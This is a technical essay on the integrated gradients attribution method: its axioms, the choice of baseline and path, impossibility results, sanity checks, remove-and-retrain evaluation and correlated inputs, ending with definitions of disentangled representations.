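The argument for the straight line has a separate gap. Symmetry preservation applies only when two variables have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. It does not apply at (2, 3), so it cannot justify splitting the product into (3, 3).

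Lerma and Lucas use this gap to construct a counterexample. Their route is straight when the two values match and bends by an amount that depends on how far they differ. For the product at (2, 3), it gives about 3.17 to x₁ and 2.83 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give another curve that preserves symmetry, for which the same calculation gives about 1.85 and 4.15. The two curves therefore rank the inputs in opposite orders. Lerma and Lucas admit that their curve is artificial and see no reason to use it instead of a straight line. But *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) proposes a route for practical use that adapts to the network, and claims that this route preserves symmetry.

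### Four later characterizations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the gap with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when the units change. For example, a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit if the model is adjusted to match. One can then rescale any problem so that every input runs from 0 to 1. Symmetry preservation now applies to every pair of inputs and forces the route to be a straight line, and the route stays straight when one restores the original units. Among monotone methods with a single route, integrated gradients is the only one that satisfies both axioms.

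Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other three results do not assume a path method. One shows that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. They concede that proportionality seems more natural for investors who share a return than for the inputs of a network.

Another uniqueness result combines completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) with symmetric monotonicity. Under this last axiom, if a function F is never steeper in one input than a function G is in another, F's input must not receive a larger attribution per unit of change than G's. For example, x₁³/3 has the same slope in x₁ as x₁² × x₂ has in x₂, namely x₁². At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), completeness gives x₁ an attribution of 1/3 in x₁³/3, so x₂ must also get 1/3 in x₁² × x₂. Integrated gradients gives x₂ this value, but baseline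 Shapley gives it 1/2. For ReLU networks, the result requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that does not rely on derivatives.

The remaining result assumes that, in a product of powers measured from the baseline, each variable gets credit in proportion to its exponent. It also requires that the attributions for a function's Taylor approximations approach those for the function itself. For x₁¹⁰⁰ × x₂, x₁ gets 100/101 of the total, whereas baseline Shapley gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but it is not obviously wrong, because setting either variable to zero makes the whole product zero. This characterization is the least informative justification for the method, because it assumes the attributions for these products and derives all the others from them.

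### What uniqueness proves about usefulness

Under these theorems, anyone who accepts one of the sets of axioms must also accept integrated gradients for the functions the theorem covers, but someone who prefers the equal split for min(x₁, x₂) can reject proportionality instead. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and suggest using the less common axioms to judge where integrated gradients is appropriate.

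Satisfying the axioms also doesn't ensure that a method gives users the information they want. At (2, 3), integrated gradients gives (3, 3) both for x₁ × x₂ and for 1.5x₁ + x₂. If x₁ drops to 0, the product falls from 6 to 0, but the sum falls only to 3. Someone deciding whether to remove x₁ needs to know which function the network computes, and the attributions can't show this even if the method is unique. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic that the network uses.

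Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to ignore how a network computes its output. The two ReLU networks that DeepLIFT treats differently subtract 1 at different stages, but a method that satisfies the axiom must give them identical attributions. That is reasonable if the goal is to learn how the output depends on the inputs, but an explanation of how the network computes the output would have to show such differences.

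## The choice of baseline and path

Someone who accepts all the axioms still has to choose a baseline, and the choice can change the attributions considerably. For F = x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives each input an attribution of 3. With the baseline (1, 0), the path runs through the points (1 + α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂ = 3α, which averages 1.5, and x₁ moves by 1, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1.5. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁ = 1 + α, which averages 1.5, and x₂ moves by 3, so x₂ gets 4.5. The attributions still sum to 6 because F is 0 at both baselines.

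Both answers are correct. The second comparison starts with x₁ already at 1, so x₁ gets credit only for its rise from 1 to 2. Completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use, and neither does the rule of thumb that a baseline should score close to zero, since both baselines do.

With a black baseline, the attributions for the red square explain why the network detects a square rather than nothing. If the baseline is a red circle of the same size in the same place, they explain why it detects a square rather than a circle. Only the pixels near the corners differ between those two images, so only they can get an attribution, and colour gets none because it doesn't change. If the baseline is a blue square in the same place, only the colour differs. The attributions then add up to zero if the network detects only corners, because it scores both squares 0.9, and to a positive number if it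 relies on red.

Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 climate example by Mamalakis and colleagues, in which a network predicted the global average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. For 2022, it predicted 15.4°C. With a baseline of zero, the attributions explained the difference between 15.4°C and 0°C and covered the tropics and subtropics broadly. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explained the warming since then and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With a map for 2025 as the baseline, they explained a difference of only 0.3°C and were small everywhere.

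### What counts as a missing input

People often describe the baseline as an input that lacks the relevant information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) connects the choice of baseline to the wider problem of defining this "missingness". A network needs a number in every input position, so some value has to represent a missing pixel.

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue for an all-zero baseline. In their view, people and networks both read an image relative to black, just as people judge a car's speed relative to the ground without saying so. They also say that finding an input that produces a desired output, such as a score of zero, is extremely hard, so they fix the input and accept whatever output results. For example, the object detector DETR still produces boxes and class scores for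 a black image.

Zero means different things in different networks. As Higgs and colleagues note, if a program standardises its inputs by subtracting the average, zero represents the average state. In the raw coordinates of the Lorenz-63 weather model, zero is a state the system never visits.

In some data, a low value is the important finding. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) give two medical examples in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. In manometry, which maps pressure in the oesophagus during swallowing, disease can appear as an absence of normal pressure. On a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung can appear as a dark area. They distinguish two kinds of missingness. Basic missingness requires only that the baseline's score for the disease be close to neutral. Semantic missingness also requires the baseline to be a plausible scan and close to the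 input, which roughly means the same patient's scan without the disease.

### How a baseline or path can mislead

With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution, which is a problem when the dark areas carry information. Suppose the invented classifier also had to tell discs from rings. The black hole distinguishes a ring from a disc, but its pixels would get zero, and all the attribution would go to the coloured pixels around it. A white baseline causes the same problem for white pixels. *GANMEX*, a paper on generating better baselines, also argues that single-colour baselines are the reason some maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

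The points between baseline and input may also be unlike anything in the training data. For example, the midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure. The network still has gradients there and completeness still holds, but training never tested whether the network behaves sensibly at such points. This is more a reason for caution than a measured error. Geiger and colleagues call the effect on attributions poorly understood, and Higgs and colleagues say that nobody has yet quantified it for realistic models of the Earth system.

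The slopes can also fluctuate rapidly along the path. In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) link these fluctuations to the speckled look of some attribution maps. The fluctuations are real properties of the function, so a map that includes them isn't wrong, but it is hard to read.

A path may run through a region where the output is flat. For x₁ × x₂ at (2, 0) with baseline (0, 0), x₂ stays at 0 along the whole path, so the product does too, and both attributions are zero. Yet raising x₂ to 3 would raise the output to 6. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general weakness of gradient methods, because a slope can be zero even where a larger change would matter.

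Whether these zeros are an error depends on the question. They correctly show that neither input contributed to a change in the output, since the output stayed constant along the path, but they don't show what would happen if x₂ rose. The attributions also depend on the baseline. From (0, 3), where the product is also 0, the path to (2, 0) gives 3 to x₁ and −3 to x₂, because the rise in x₁ raises the output and the fall in x₂ lowers it by the same amount.

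A real error occurs when the output changes between the points where the program computes the slope. If the output rises from 0 to 1 between α = 0.501 and α = 0.509, the slope is zero at all of a hundred evenly spaced points, so every attribution is zero. The sum check detects this error. Pramanik and colleagues warn that integrated gradients can understate influence near sharp transitions. This is true of such a sum but not of the exact integral, which always includes the whole change.

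Their method for language models adds a measure of curvature and the effect of masking each token. They tested it on 2,000 passages that each combined an irrelevant story with a text that answered a question. Integrated gradients put slightly more weight on the story than on the text with the answer, scoring between −0.41 and −0.28 on four models, while their method scored between 4.25 and 5.10. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines the score as the difference between two shares of a total of 1. Their method's attributions are never negative, so its score could not be above 1 under that definition.

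### What the remedies give up

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues published in 2021, uses many training examples as baselines and averages the attributions. The averages add up to the output minus the average output for the baselines. If the baselines for the product are (0, 0) and (1, 0), x₁ gets (3 + 1.5)/2 = 2.25 and x₂ gets 3.75. Black pixels no longer get zero automatically, but each attribution now combines comparisons with several baselines.

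According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), expected gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background. In the red square example, this may happen if some training images have a blue circle on the right. The black pixels there differ from those baselines, so they can get an attribution for not being part of a circle. That reasonably explains why this image scores higher than the average image, but few people would read the map that way.

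A baseline made by blurring the input keeps the broad pattern of light and colour but removes the detail. Pixels deep inside a large, evenly coloured area hardly change, so they get almost no attribution, and the map can't show that the network relies on their colour. Another variant also changes the path, by gradually reducing the blur. The intermediate images look like out-of-focus photographs, and *Guided Integrated Gradients* reports that this variant produces fewer artefacts. But the attributions depend on the order in which coarse and fine detail appear.

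*Guided Integrated Gradients* keeps the baseline but changes the path. A straight line changes all pixels at the same rate, whereas the guided path changes the least important ones first. In the paper's example photograph of a flower pot, this leaves less noise outside the pot. But the guided path depends on the network, so linearity can fail, because the average of two networks may have a different path from either of them. Black pixels still get zero attribution if the baseline is black.

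Kamalov and colleagues average integrated gradients over baselines chosen at random along the straight path. A baseline at point s includes only the slopes from s onwards, so the slope at α is weighted by the share of baselines that come before it. If the baselines are spread evenly, that share is α, and one can multiply each slope by α instead of sampling. For the product with starting baseline (0, 0), each input then gets 2 instead of 3. The total of 4 is the output, 6, minus the average output along the path, 2.

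They prove that this cuts the variance caused by noise in the slopes to a third, if the noise at different points is unrelated. Their test on three small functions added noise of this kind, so it confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how real networks behave. Lower variance also doesn't guarantee a clearer map, because the attributions shrink too. For a linear function, the attributions halve while the typical size of the noise falls only to 58 per cent of what it was, so the noise becomes larger relative to the attributions.

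An earlier version lets the user choose any weight for each part of the path. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah, 2025) uses the weight e^α, which emphasises points near the input. For the product, each input then receives 6, and the total of 12 is twice the change in output. Completeness generally fails unless the weight is 1 everywhere. The paper's evidence is a set of example maps of brain scans whose highlighted regions match clinical expectations, which shows that the maps are plausible but not that they are faithful.

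A counterfactual baseline is a copy of the input without the property in question, such as a generated healthy version of a diseased scan. Geiger and colleagues prove that if this version differs from the scan only in the diseased pixels, all other pixels get an attribution of exactly zero. This follows from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, whatever the classifier computes, so a clean attribution map may be due to the baseline more than to the classifier. Suppose the classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. If the generated healthy scan keeps the label, the label's pixels get zero attribution. The only warning is that the attributions have a small total, because the healthy version still scores high for disease.

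Generated scans are never perfect, so Geiger and colleagues also bound the error that an imperfect one can cause. They show that moving the baseline by a distance δ changes the attributions by at most C × δ, where C depends on how steep and how curved the function is. For the product, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions by about 2.1, within the bound of 4.8. A baseline closer to the ideal therefore has a smaller upper bound on its error, though its actual error may not be smaller.

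### A comparison on medical scans

Geiger and colleagues compared these baselines on manometry recordings, chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and brain scans with and without tumours. They evaluated 80 recordings, 263 X-rays and 277 brain scans that showed disease, each with the diseased region marked. They made healthy versions of these with a variational autoencoder and a diffusion model. They adjusted the autoencoder until the classifier was 99 per cent confident that the result was healthy. The diffusion model adds noise to the scan and then removes it in a way that favours healthy images, without using the classifier. The table gives the share of total attribution that fell outside the marked region.

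| Baseline or method | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| All ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred input | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Expected gradients | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Guided path from zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Healthy version (autoencoder) | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Healthy version (diffusion) | 75% | 85% | 60% |

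The healthy versions did best overall, but most of the attribution still fell outside the marked region. The guided path gave the same results as the straight one, so changing the baseline mattered more here than changing the path. The gains were smallest for X-rays, where the generators also worked least well. On a measure of distance from real healthy scans, diseased X-rays scored 414 and the autoencoder's "healthy" versions scored 388.

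Some of the improvement may come from the generator, since it mostly altered the diseased region and integrated gradients gives unaltered pixels an attribution of zero. The difference between the image and its healthy version provides a check, because it doesn't use the classifier's gradients. For the autoencoder's manometry images, 87 per cent of that difference fell outside the marked region, compared with 72 per cent of the attribution from integrated gradients. The classifier's gradients therefore did add information.

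However, overlap with a doctor's markings measures a map's plausibility. Geiger and colleagues tried to test whether the marked regions drove the predictions. They took the zero-baseline map, deleted everything outside the marked region and replaced the remaining pixels in order of attribution. If those pixels mattered most, the classifier's confidence should have fallen quickly, but it did not on any of the three datasets. Either the classifier used evidence outside the marked regions or the alterations themselves disrupted its output, and the test could not distinguish between the two. If the classifier did use outside evidence, a map confined to the marked region would be wrong.

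They also inserted artificial tumours into healthy brain scans, so the original scan was an exact healthy version of each image. The maps got steadily worse as the baseline changed from the original scan to the generated ones and then to zeros. This supports the claim that closer baselines give cleaner maps, but the map made with the original scan was guaranteed to look perfect, because only the tumour's pixels differed from that baseline.

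### A comparison with known equations

Higgs and colleagues had a more independent reference for their Lorenz-63 network. Because they knew the system's equations, they could calculate the true slope of the forecast with respect to each variable. They put these slopes into the integrated gradients formula in place of the network's, with the average state as baseline. They built a second reference for gradient times input in the same way, and compared the methods with both references at 500 points.

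Except for one relevance propagation rule, the sizes of each method's attributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for its own family, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the other family's reference. The signs were less affected, agreeing in 90 to 100 per cent of cases with the matching reference and 65 to 76 per cent with the other. Someone who used the wrong reference would therefore have judged an accurate method to be poor. The two families differ both in the state they measure from and in whether they average slopes along a path, so the baseline alone does not account for the gap.

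This test shows whether the network's slopes match the true ones. The agreement was weakest in the stable parts of the system, where the network's forecasts were most accurate. The test can't show whether the average state is a good baseline, because the reference uses the same baseline and the same straight path.

### Whether a baseline can be neutral

Some baselines are poor choices for many purposes. Random noise, for example, was the worst or second-worst in the table for every type of scan. But no simple baseline was best for all of them. Of the simple baselines, expected gradients did best for manometry, the blurred input for X-rays and all zeros for brain scans, where tumours mostly appear as bright areas.

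Semantic missingness depends on a particular question, in this case why the classifier considers this scan diseased rather than healthy, so it doesn't provide a general rule for choosing a baseline. A doctor deciding between two diseases would need a baseline that shows the other disease. Similarly, Cui and Fan's black image suits someone who wants to know what the network responds to in a picture compared with darkness, but not someone who wants to know why it classified the picture as "square" rather than "circle".

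Justifying a baseline therefore requires naming the user's question. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that studies should report theirs. Higgs and colleagues recommend deriving the baseline from the scientific question and stating it with every attribution. If the temperature network's attribution map for 2022 is shown without its baseline, readers can't tell whether it explains more than a century of warming or a difference of 0.3°C from 2025.

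## What an attribution score does and does not let one infer

Even with a well-chosen baseline, a high attribution does not imply that raising the input would raise the output. For example, let F(t) = t, and let G start at 0, rise with slope 3 until t = 1/2, and then fall with slope 1. Both functions go from 0 at the baseline t = 0 to 1 at the input t = 1, so their average slope is 1 and integrated gradients gives the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. But lowering the input from 1 to 0.9 lowers F to 0.9 and raises G to 1.1.

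A zero attribution is no more informative about how small changes to the input affect the output. If G's first slope is 1 instead of 3, G ends at 0 and the input gets an attribution of 0, but lowering the input from 1 to 0.9 still raises the output by 0.1. More generally, a first slope of 2a + 1 gives an attribution of a for any number a, while the slope near the input stays at −1.

With one input, the attribution correctly predicts how the output changes when that input is reset to its baseline value. With several inputs, this prediction can be wrong, as it is for the product x₁ × x₂.

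### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a theorem that generalizes this kind of example. They consider two uses of attribution. One is recourse, which means advising someone how to change an input to get a better result, such as a loan. The other is finding spurious features, such as by checking whether a network's diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray. Both require knowing how the output changes when an input changes slightly.

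"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats the user as someone running a statistical test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the input near its current value, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with some probability. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis across all models for which it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it across all models for which the alternative is true.

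By the theorem, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1 for any complete and linear attribution method. Tossing a coin without looking at the model already achieves a total of 1. The limit arises because F and G both have an attribution of 1, so a user who sees only that number must reject with the same probability p for both. The user is then right about F with probability 1 − p and about G with probability p, which add up to 1.

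The first assumption is that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is usually true of a black image. The second is that the class of models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Completeness and linearity extend the one-input example to many inputs. Linearity here means that if a function is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get in its own function. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore use functions that depend on only one input. A method with both properties must attribute the whole change in output to that input, so the theorem covers Shapley values as well as integrated gradients.

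The new theorem applies at any input, while earlier results were narrower. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved that continuous attribution methods can fail to give good recourse near a decision boundary, where the right direction of change flips.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The attributions for F and G still correctly divide the change from the baseline. The theorem is about a different question, so it gives no reason to doubt completeness or the uniqueness results. It also covers only conclusions drawn from attributions alone, so it remains reasonable to use attributions to suggest what to check. In the chemistry network W1N2, for example, identical attributions for differently bonded atoms suggested a fault, which the network's design then confirmed.

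The worst-case standard is also demanding, because one contrived exception could give a rule a specificity of zero even if the rule is right for almost every trained network. Users who know more about their model can do better. For a linear model, for example, the attributions give every slope exactly, provided each input differs from its baseline value. But knowing only a limit on how steep the model can be is not enough, because the counterexamples can stay within that limit.

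The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for very small changes to the input, because the gradient measures the slope at that input. It would therefore distinguish F from G. It fails for larger changes, as it does for the saturated ReLU.

Bilodeau and colleagues also try to show that errors are common among simple models. They consider functions of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, and state that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. Their statement holds if the baseline values average zero, but not for every baseline. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs disagree only when a is between 0.5 and about 0.56, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

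### Experiments on eight datasets

The experiments provide better evidence about trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as wine, credit and the age of shellfish, and three sets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples. They then changed one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed.

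For recourse, the test was whether a higher attribution meant that raising the input would raise the output. For spurious features, it was whether a large attribution, positive or negative, meant that the output was unusually sensitive to the input. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular approximation of Shapley values, performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

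Part of the recourse result may be due to the rule that turned attributions into predictions. An attribution includes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so its sign also depends on which side of the baseline the input lies. For the function 2x with baseline 0, the input −1 gets an attribution of −2, although raising it would raise the output. The tabular data were centred on zero, so many inputs lay below the all-zero baseline, and the rule would have given wrong predictions for them even with a linear model. A baseline with every input at its minimum avoids this problem, and it generally did better. Dividing the attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ would also avoid it. But the sign problem cannot explain the poor results for images, where no pixel is darker than the black baseline, or for spurious features, where the test ignored the sign.

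### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. To test whether an input matters within a given range, one samples values from that range and checks whether the output changes. If the input has no effect there, the output never changes, so the test gives no false positives. If the output does change somewhere in the range, a limit on how steeply it can vary means it also changes at nearby values, so each sample has a known minimum chance of detecting the effect.

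Suppose the output can change by at most the amount the input changes, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 within a range of 0.05. By the paper's formula, each sample detects the effect with probability 0.4, so five samples detect it with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and for ten pixels that may all vary together, the paper gives roughly 20,000 runs for a probability of over 90 per cent. This figure is for the worst case, where the effect could occur at any combination of values.

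For the red square, the equivalent test is to recolour it blue and see whether the score changes. That takes one run and shows the effect of colour better than any attribution map. But someone has to think of colour first, and the network must be able to handle the altered image normally.

### Randomising weights and labels

To test whether an attribution map depends on what the network has learned, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones. The integrated gradients map kept the outline of the bird in the input image, but the signs of the attributions changed. Randomising only one layer gave a visually similar result.

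Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so it has learned nothing general about what the labels mean. When they compared its integrated gradients maps with those of a normally trained network, the signs had changed again, but the shape of a handwritten digit was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst might mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

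Their comparisons, like those of Bilodeau and colleagues, apply numerical measures to attributions and do not test analysts, so they don't show how well people can find a spurious cue when given the image, the map and the prediction together. Measuring that would require a controlled study in which the researchers plant the cue and give the maps to only some participants.

*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) traced the persistent outlines to the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. It compared integrated gradients with and without this factor as an image classifier's layers were randomised from the top down. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original map was roughly half what it was with the factor. Removing the factor also removes completeness,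 because only an average slope remains.

The same method passed the test on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and summed the attributions over each word's embedding. When they randomised the model's weights, the typical similarity to the original attributions fell to about zero. An embedding has no visible outline to preserve, and positive and negative values partly cancel in the sum. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the factor to see how much of a map comes from the input alone.

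Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result of a randomisation test depends on the task. In a picture of a single digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so maps for a trained and an untrained network may look alike even if the method is sound. They designed tasks that avoid this. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added rectangle or circle. They trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the relevant object for each network and gave a different map for an untrained one.

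Their examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not that it reliably does so on ordinary images, where the original test found almost no response. They also did not test integrated gradients. Both sides agree that a method is useless for debugging a model if its maps never depend on that model. Passing a randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

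### Removing the inputs with the highest attributions

Removal tests are meant to measure the accuracy of attributions more directly, by replacing the pixels with the highest attributions and recording how far the network's performance falls. Sundararajan and colleagues avoided such tests because replacing pixels can produce images unfamiliar to the network, which can itself lower performance.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) removed 90 per cent of the pixels at random from the photographs in ImageNet, a large standard dataset. The accuracy of a trained classifier fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A new classifier trained on such damaged images reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the information needed for the task was still there. If a test of attributions removes pixels without retraining the network, its result therefore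 reflects both the quality of the attributions and the network's poor handling of damaged images.

The proposed solution, called remove-and-retrain, computes attributions for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the altered images. A test on artificial data used 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed them in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy fell early without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until the informative inputs began to go.

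On ImageNet, a dataset of birds and one of food, integrated gradients, plain gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of pixel removal from 10 to 90 per cent. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on small images, where accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients had been removed.

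Some details of Hooker and colleagues' set-up put integrated gradients at a disadvantage. They ranked pixels by signed attribution, so pixels with strongly negative values came last even though they also affected the score. Squaring the attributions before ranking made the method perform slightly better than the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues also used only 25 steps, and Swain and Singhi's measurements on another classifier suggest that the total attribution can be off by more than a third with that few steps.

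Retraining creates a larger problem because it changes the network under study. Suppose the invented classifier relies only on red, because every square in its training set is red. A faithful attribution method identifies the colour. If one removes the colour from every image and retrains, the new classifier learns to detect corners and does just as well, so the test counts a correct attribution as a failure. Replacing all the square's pixels with grey has a similar result, because the grey patch is still a square. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different one and that redundant inputs can hide an effect, but they argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed inputs mattered to the original model.

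*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that accuracy can fall for reasons unrelated to the model. It compares removing random pixels from photographs of 200 bird species with removing one random rectangle of the same total area. Neither way of choosing pixels used information about a network.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after removing scattered pixels | Accuracy after removing one rectangle |
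|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The test favours maps with large connected patches over speckled ones like those of integrated gradients, because a network can fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours but can't recover a missing head. Song and colleagues confirmed this by blurring attribution maps before the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on a later variant of the test meant to be fairer.

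One way to test an attribution map is to remove the pixels it ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how far accuracy falls. This can give misleading scores. Suppose each image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the correct label equals the first pixel. If a badly trained model relies on the second pixel, an accurate map highlights that pixel. Removing it leaves the first pixel, so a retrained model still predicts every label and the map gets a bad score. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets a perfect score, although it contains no information about the model.

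Remove-and-retrain therefore measures how well a ranking finds the pixels that are hard to replace when predicting the label. The poor results count against using integrated gradients to find those pixels. But integrated gradients was designed to describe the network that produced the prediction, and the results are much weaker evidence that it does this incorrectly.

### Correlated inputs and equally good models

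Redundant inputs also make attributions hard to compare across networks. Suppose two sensors, with readings x₁ and x₂, always report the same temperature, and one network computes x₁ while another computes x₂. Their predictions are identical on all real data. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second. Each attribution is correct for its network, but neither shows which sensor is more important for predicting the outcome.

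*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, presents a theorem about this situation. It calls a ranking of inputs faithful if it follows the model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it orders every pair of inputs, a sense of "complete" unrelated to attributions adding up. According to the theorem, no ranking can have all three properties if two models' attributions put some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

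The proof takes four lines. A complete ranking must put one sensor first, and a stable ranking must put the same sensor first for both networks, so the ranking contradicts the attributions for one of them. The theorem is correct, but its assumption already contains most of the conclusion. Correlation matters only because it makes the two networks' attributions likely to disagree. An attribution can still be faithful to one particular network.

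The preprint also claims more broadly that ranking correlated inputs "reduces to a coin flip", but this holds only if the two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure treats them alike. If one of two sensors is noisier, their readings can be highly correlated and most networks may still rely on the better one. The preprint reports unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, which suggests that the problem is common but not universal.

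The preprint's numerical predictions are less reliable than its theorem. For models built from decision trees, it predicts that when two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the model uses the favoured one 5.3 times as often as the other. In its own simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. A computer program checked the proofs, but this shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The preprint also misdescribes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that no attribution method can be both complete and linear, although integrated gradients is both.

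Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their attributions, which gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. For the two sensors, the average is (0.5, 0.5). This is a fair summary if a scientist wants to know which measurements help predict the outcome. But it would mislead an engineer who has installed the first network and needs to know what happens if the second sensor breaks, because that network doesn't use the second sensor.

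## What disentangled means and how it is measured

An attribution scores each of a network's inputs, even if a single pixel or sensor reading means little on its own. Disentanglement instead concerns how the latents of a learned code relate to the factors that generated the data, such as the shape, colour, size and position in the invented images. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. Some codes count as disentangled under one definition but not under another, so calling a model disentangled means little without saying which definition applies.

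### One latent per factor

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, described the goal of disentangling as separating the sources that explain the data while discarding as little information as possible. They distinguished this from invariance. A classifier that discards colour is invariant to it, so its representation is useless for later tasks that depend on colour. A disentangled representation would keep colour and store it separately from shape.

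Later papers credit this review with a more specific definition, but they state it differently. According to Wang and colleagues, each latent responds to changes in one factor and hardly at all to changes in the others. According to Locatello and colleagues, a change in one factor should change one latent. A representation can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Three latents that follow only colour meet the first but not the second, because a change of colour changes all three. If one latent stores both colour and size, a change of colour may change only that latent, as the second requires, but the latent fails the first because it responds to two factors.

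Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, use modularity to mean that each latent encodes at most one factor, and compactness to mean that each factor is encoded by only one latent. According to their review of earlier work, researchers agreed that disentangled representations should be modular but disagreed about whether they should be compact.

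### Symmetries in place of factors

Both requirements assume a list of factors, which exists for artificial images but not for most real data. Higgins and colleagues start instead from the ways the world can change. In their example, a single object on a grid can move horizontally or vertically, reappearing on the opposite side when it crosses an edge, and can change colour in steps around a circle of hues. Changing its horizontal position, vertical position or colour does not affect the other two. The changes form a group, which means that any two in succession amount to another of the changes, and any change can be undone. This group splits into three subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes.

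Let f be the map from a state of the world, w, to its code. The definition has three conditions:

1. Every change g in the world has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart, so f(g · w) = g · f(w).
3. The space of codes splits into parts, and each subgroup changes only its own part.

A stricter version also requires each counterpart to be a matrix that multiplies the code. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) proposes a way to measure this version.

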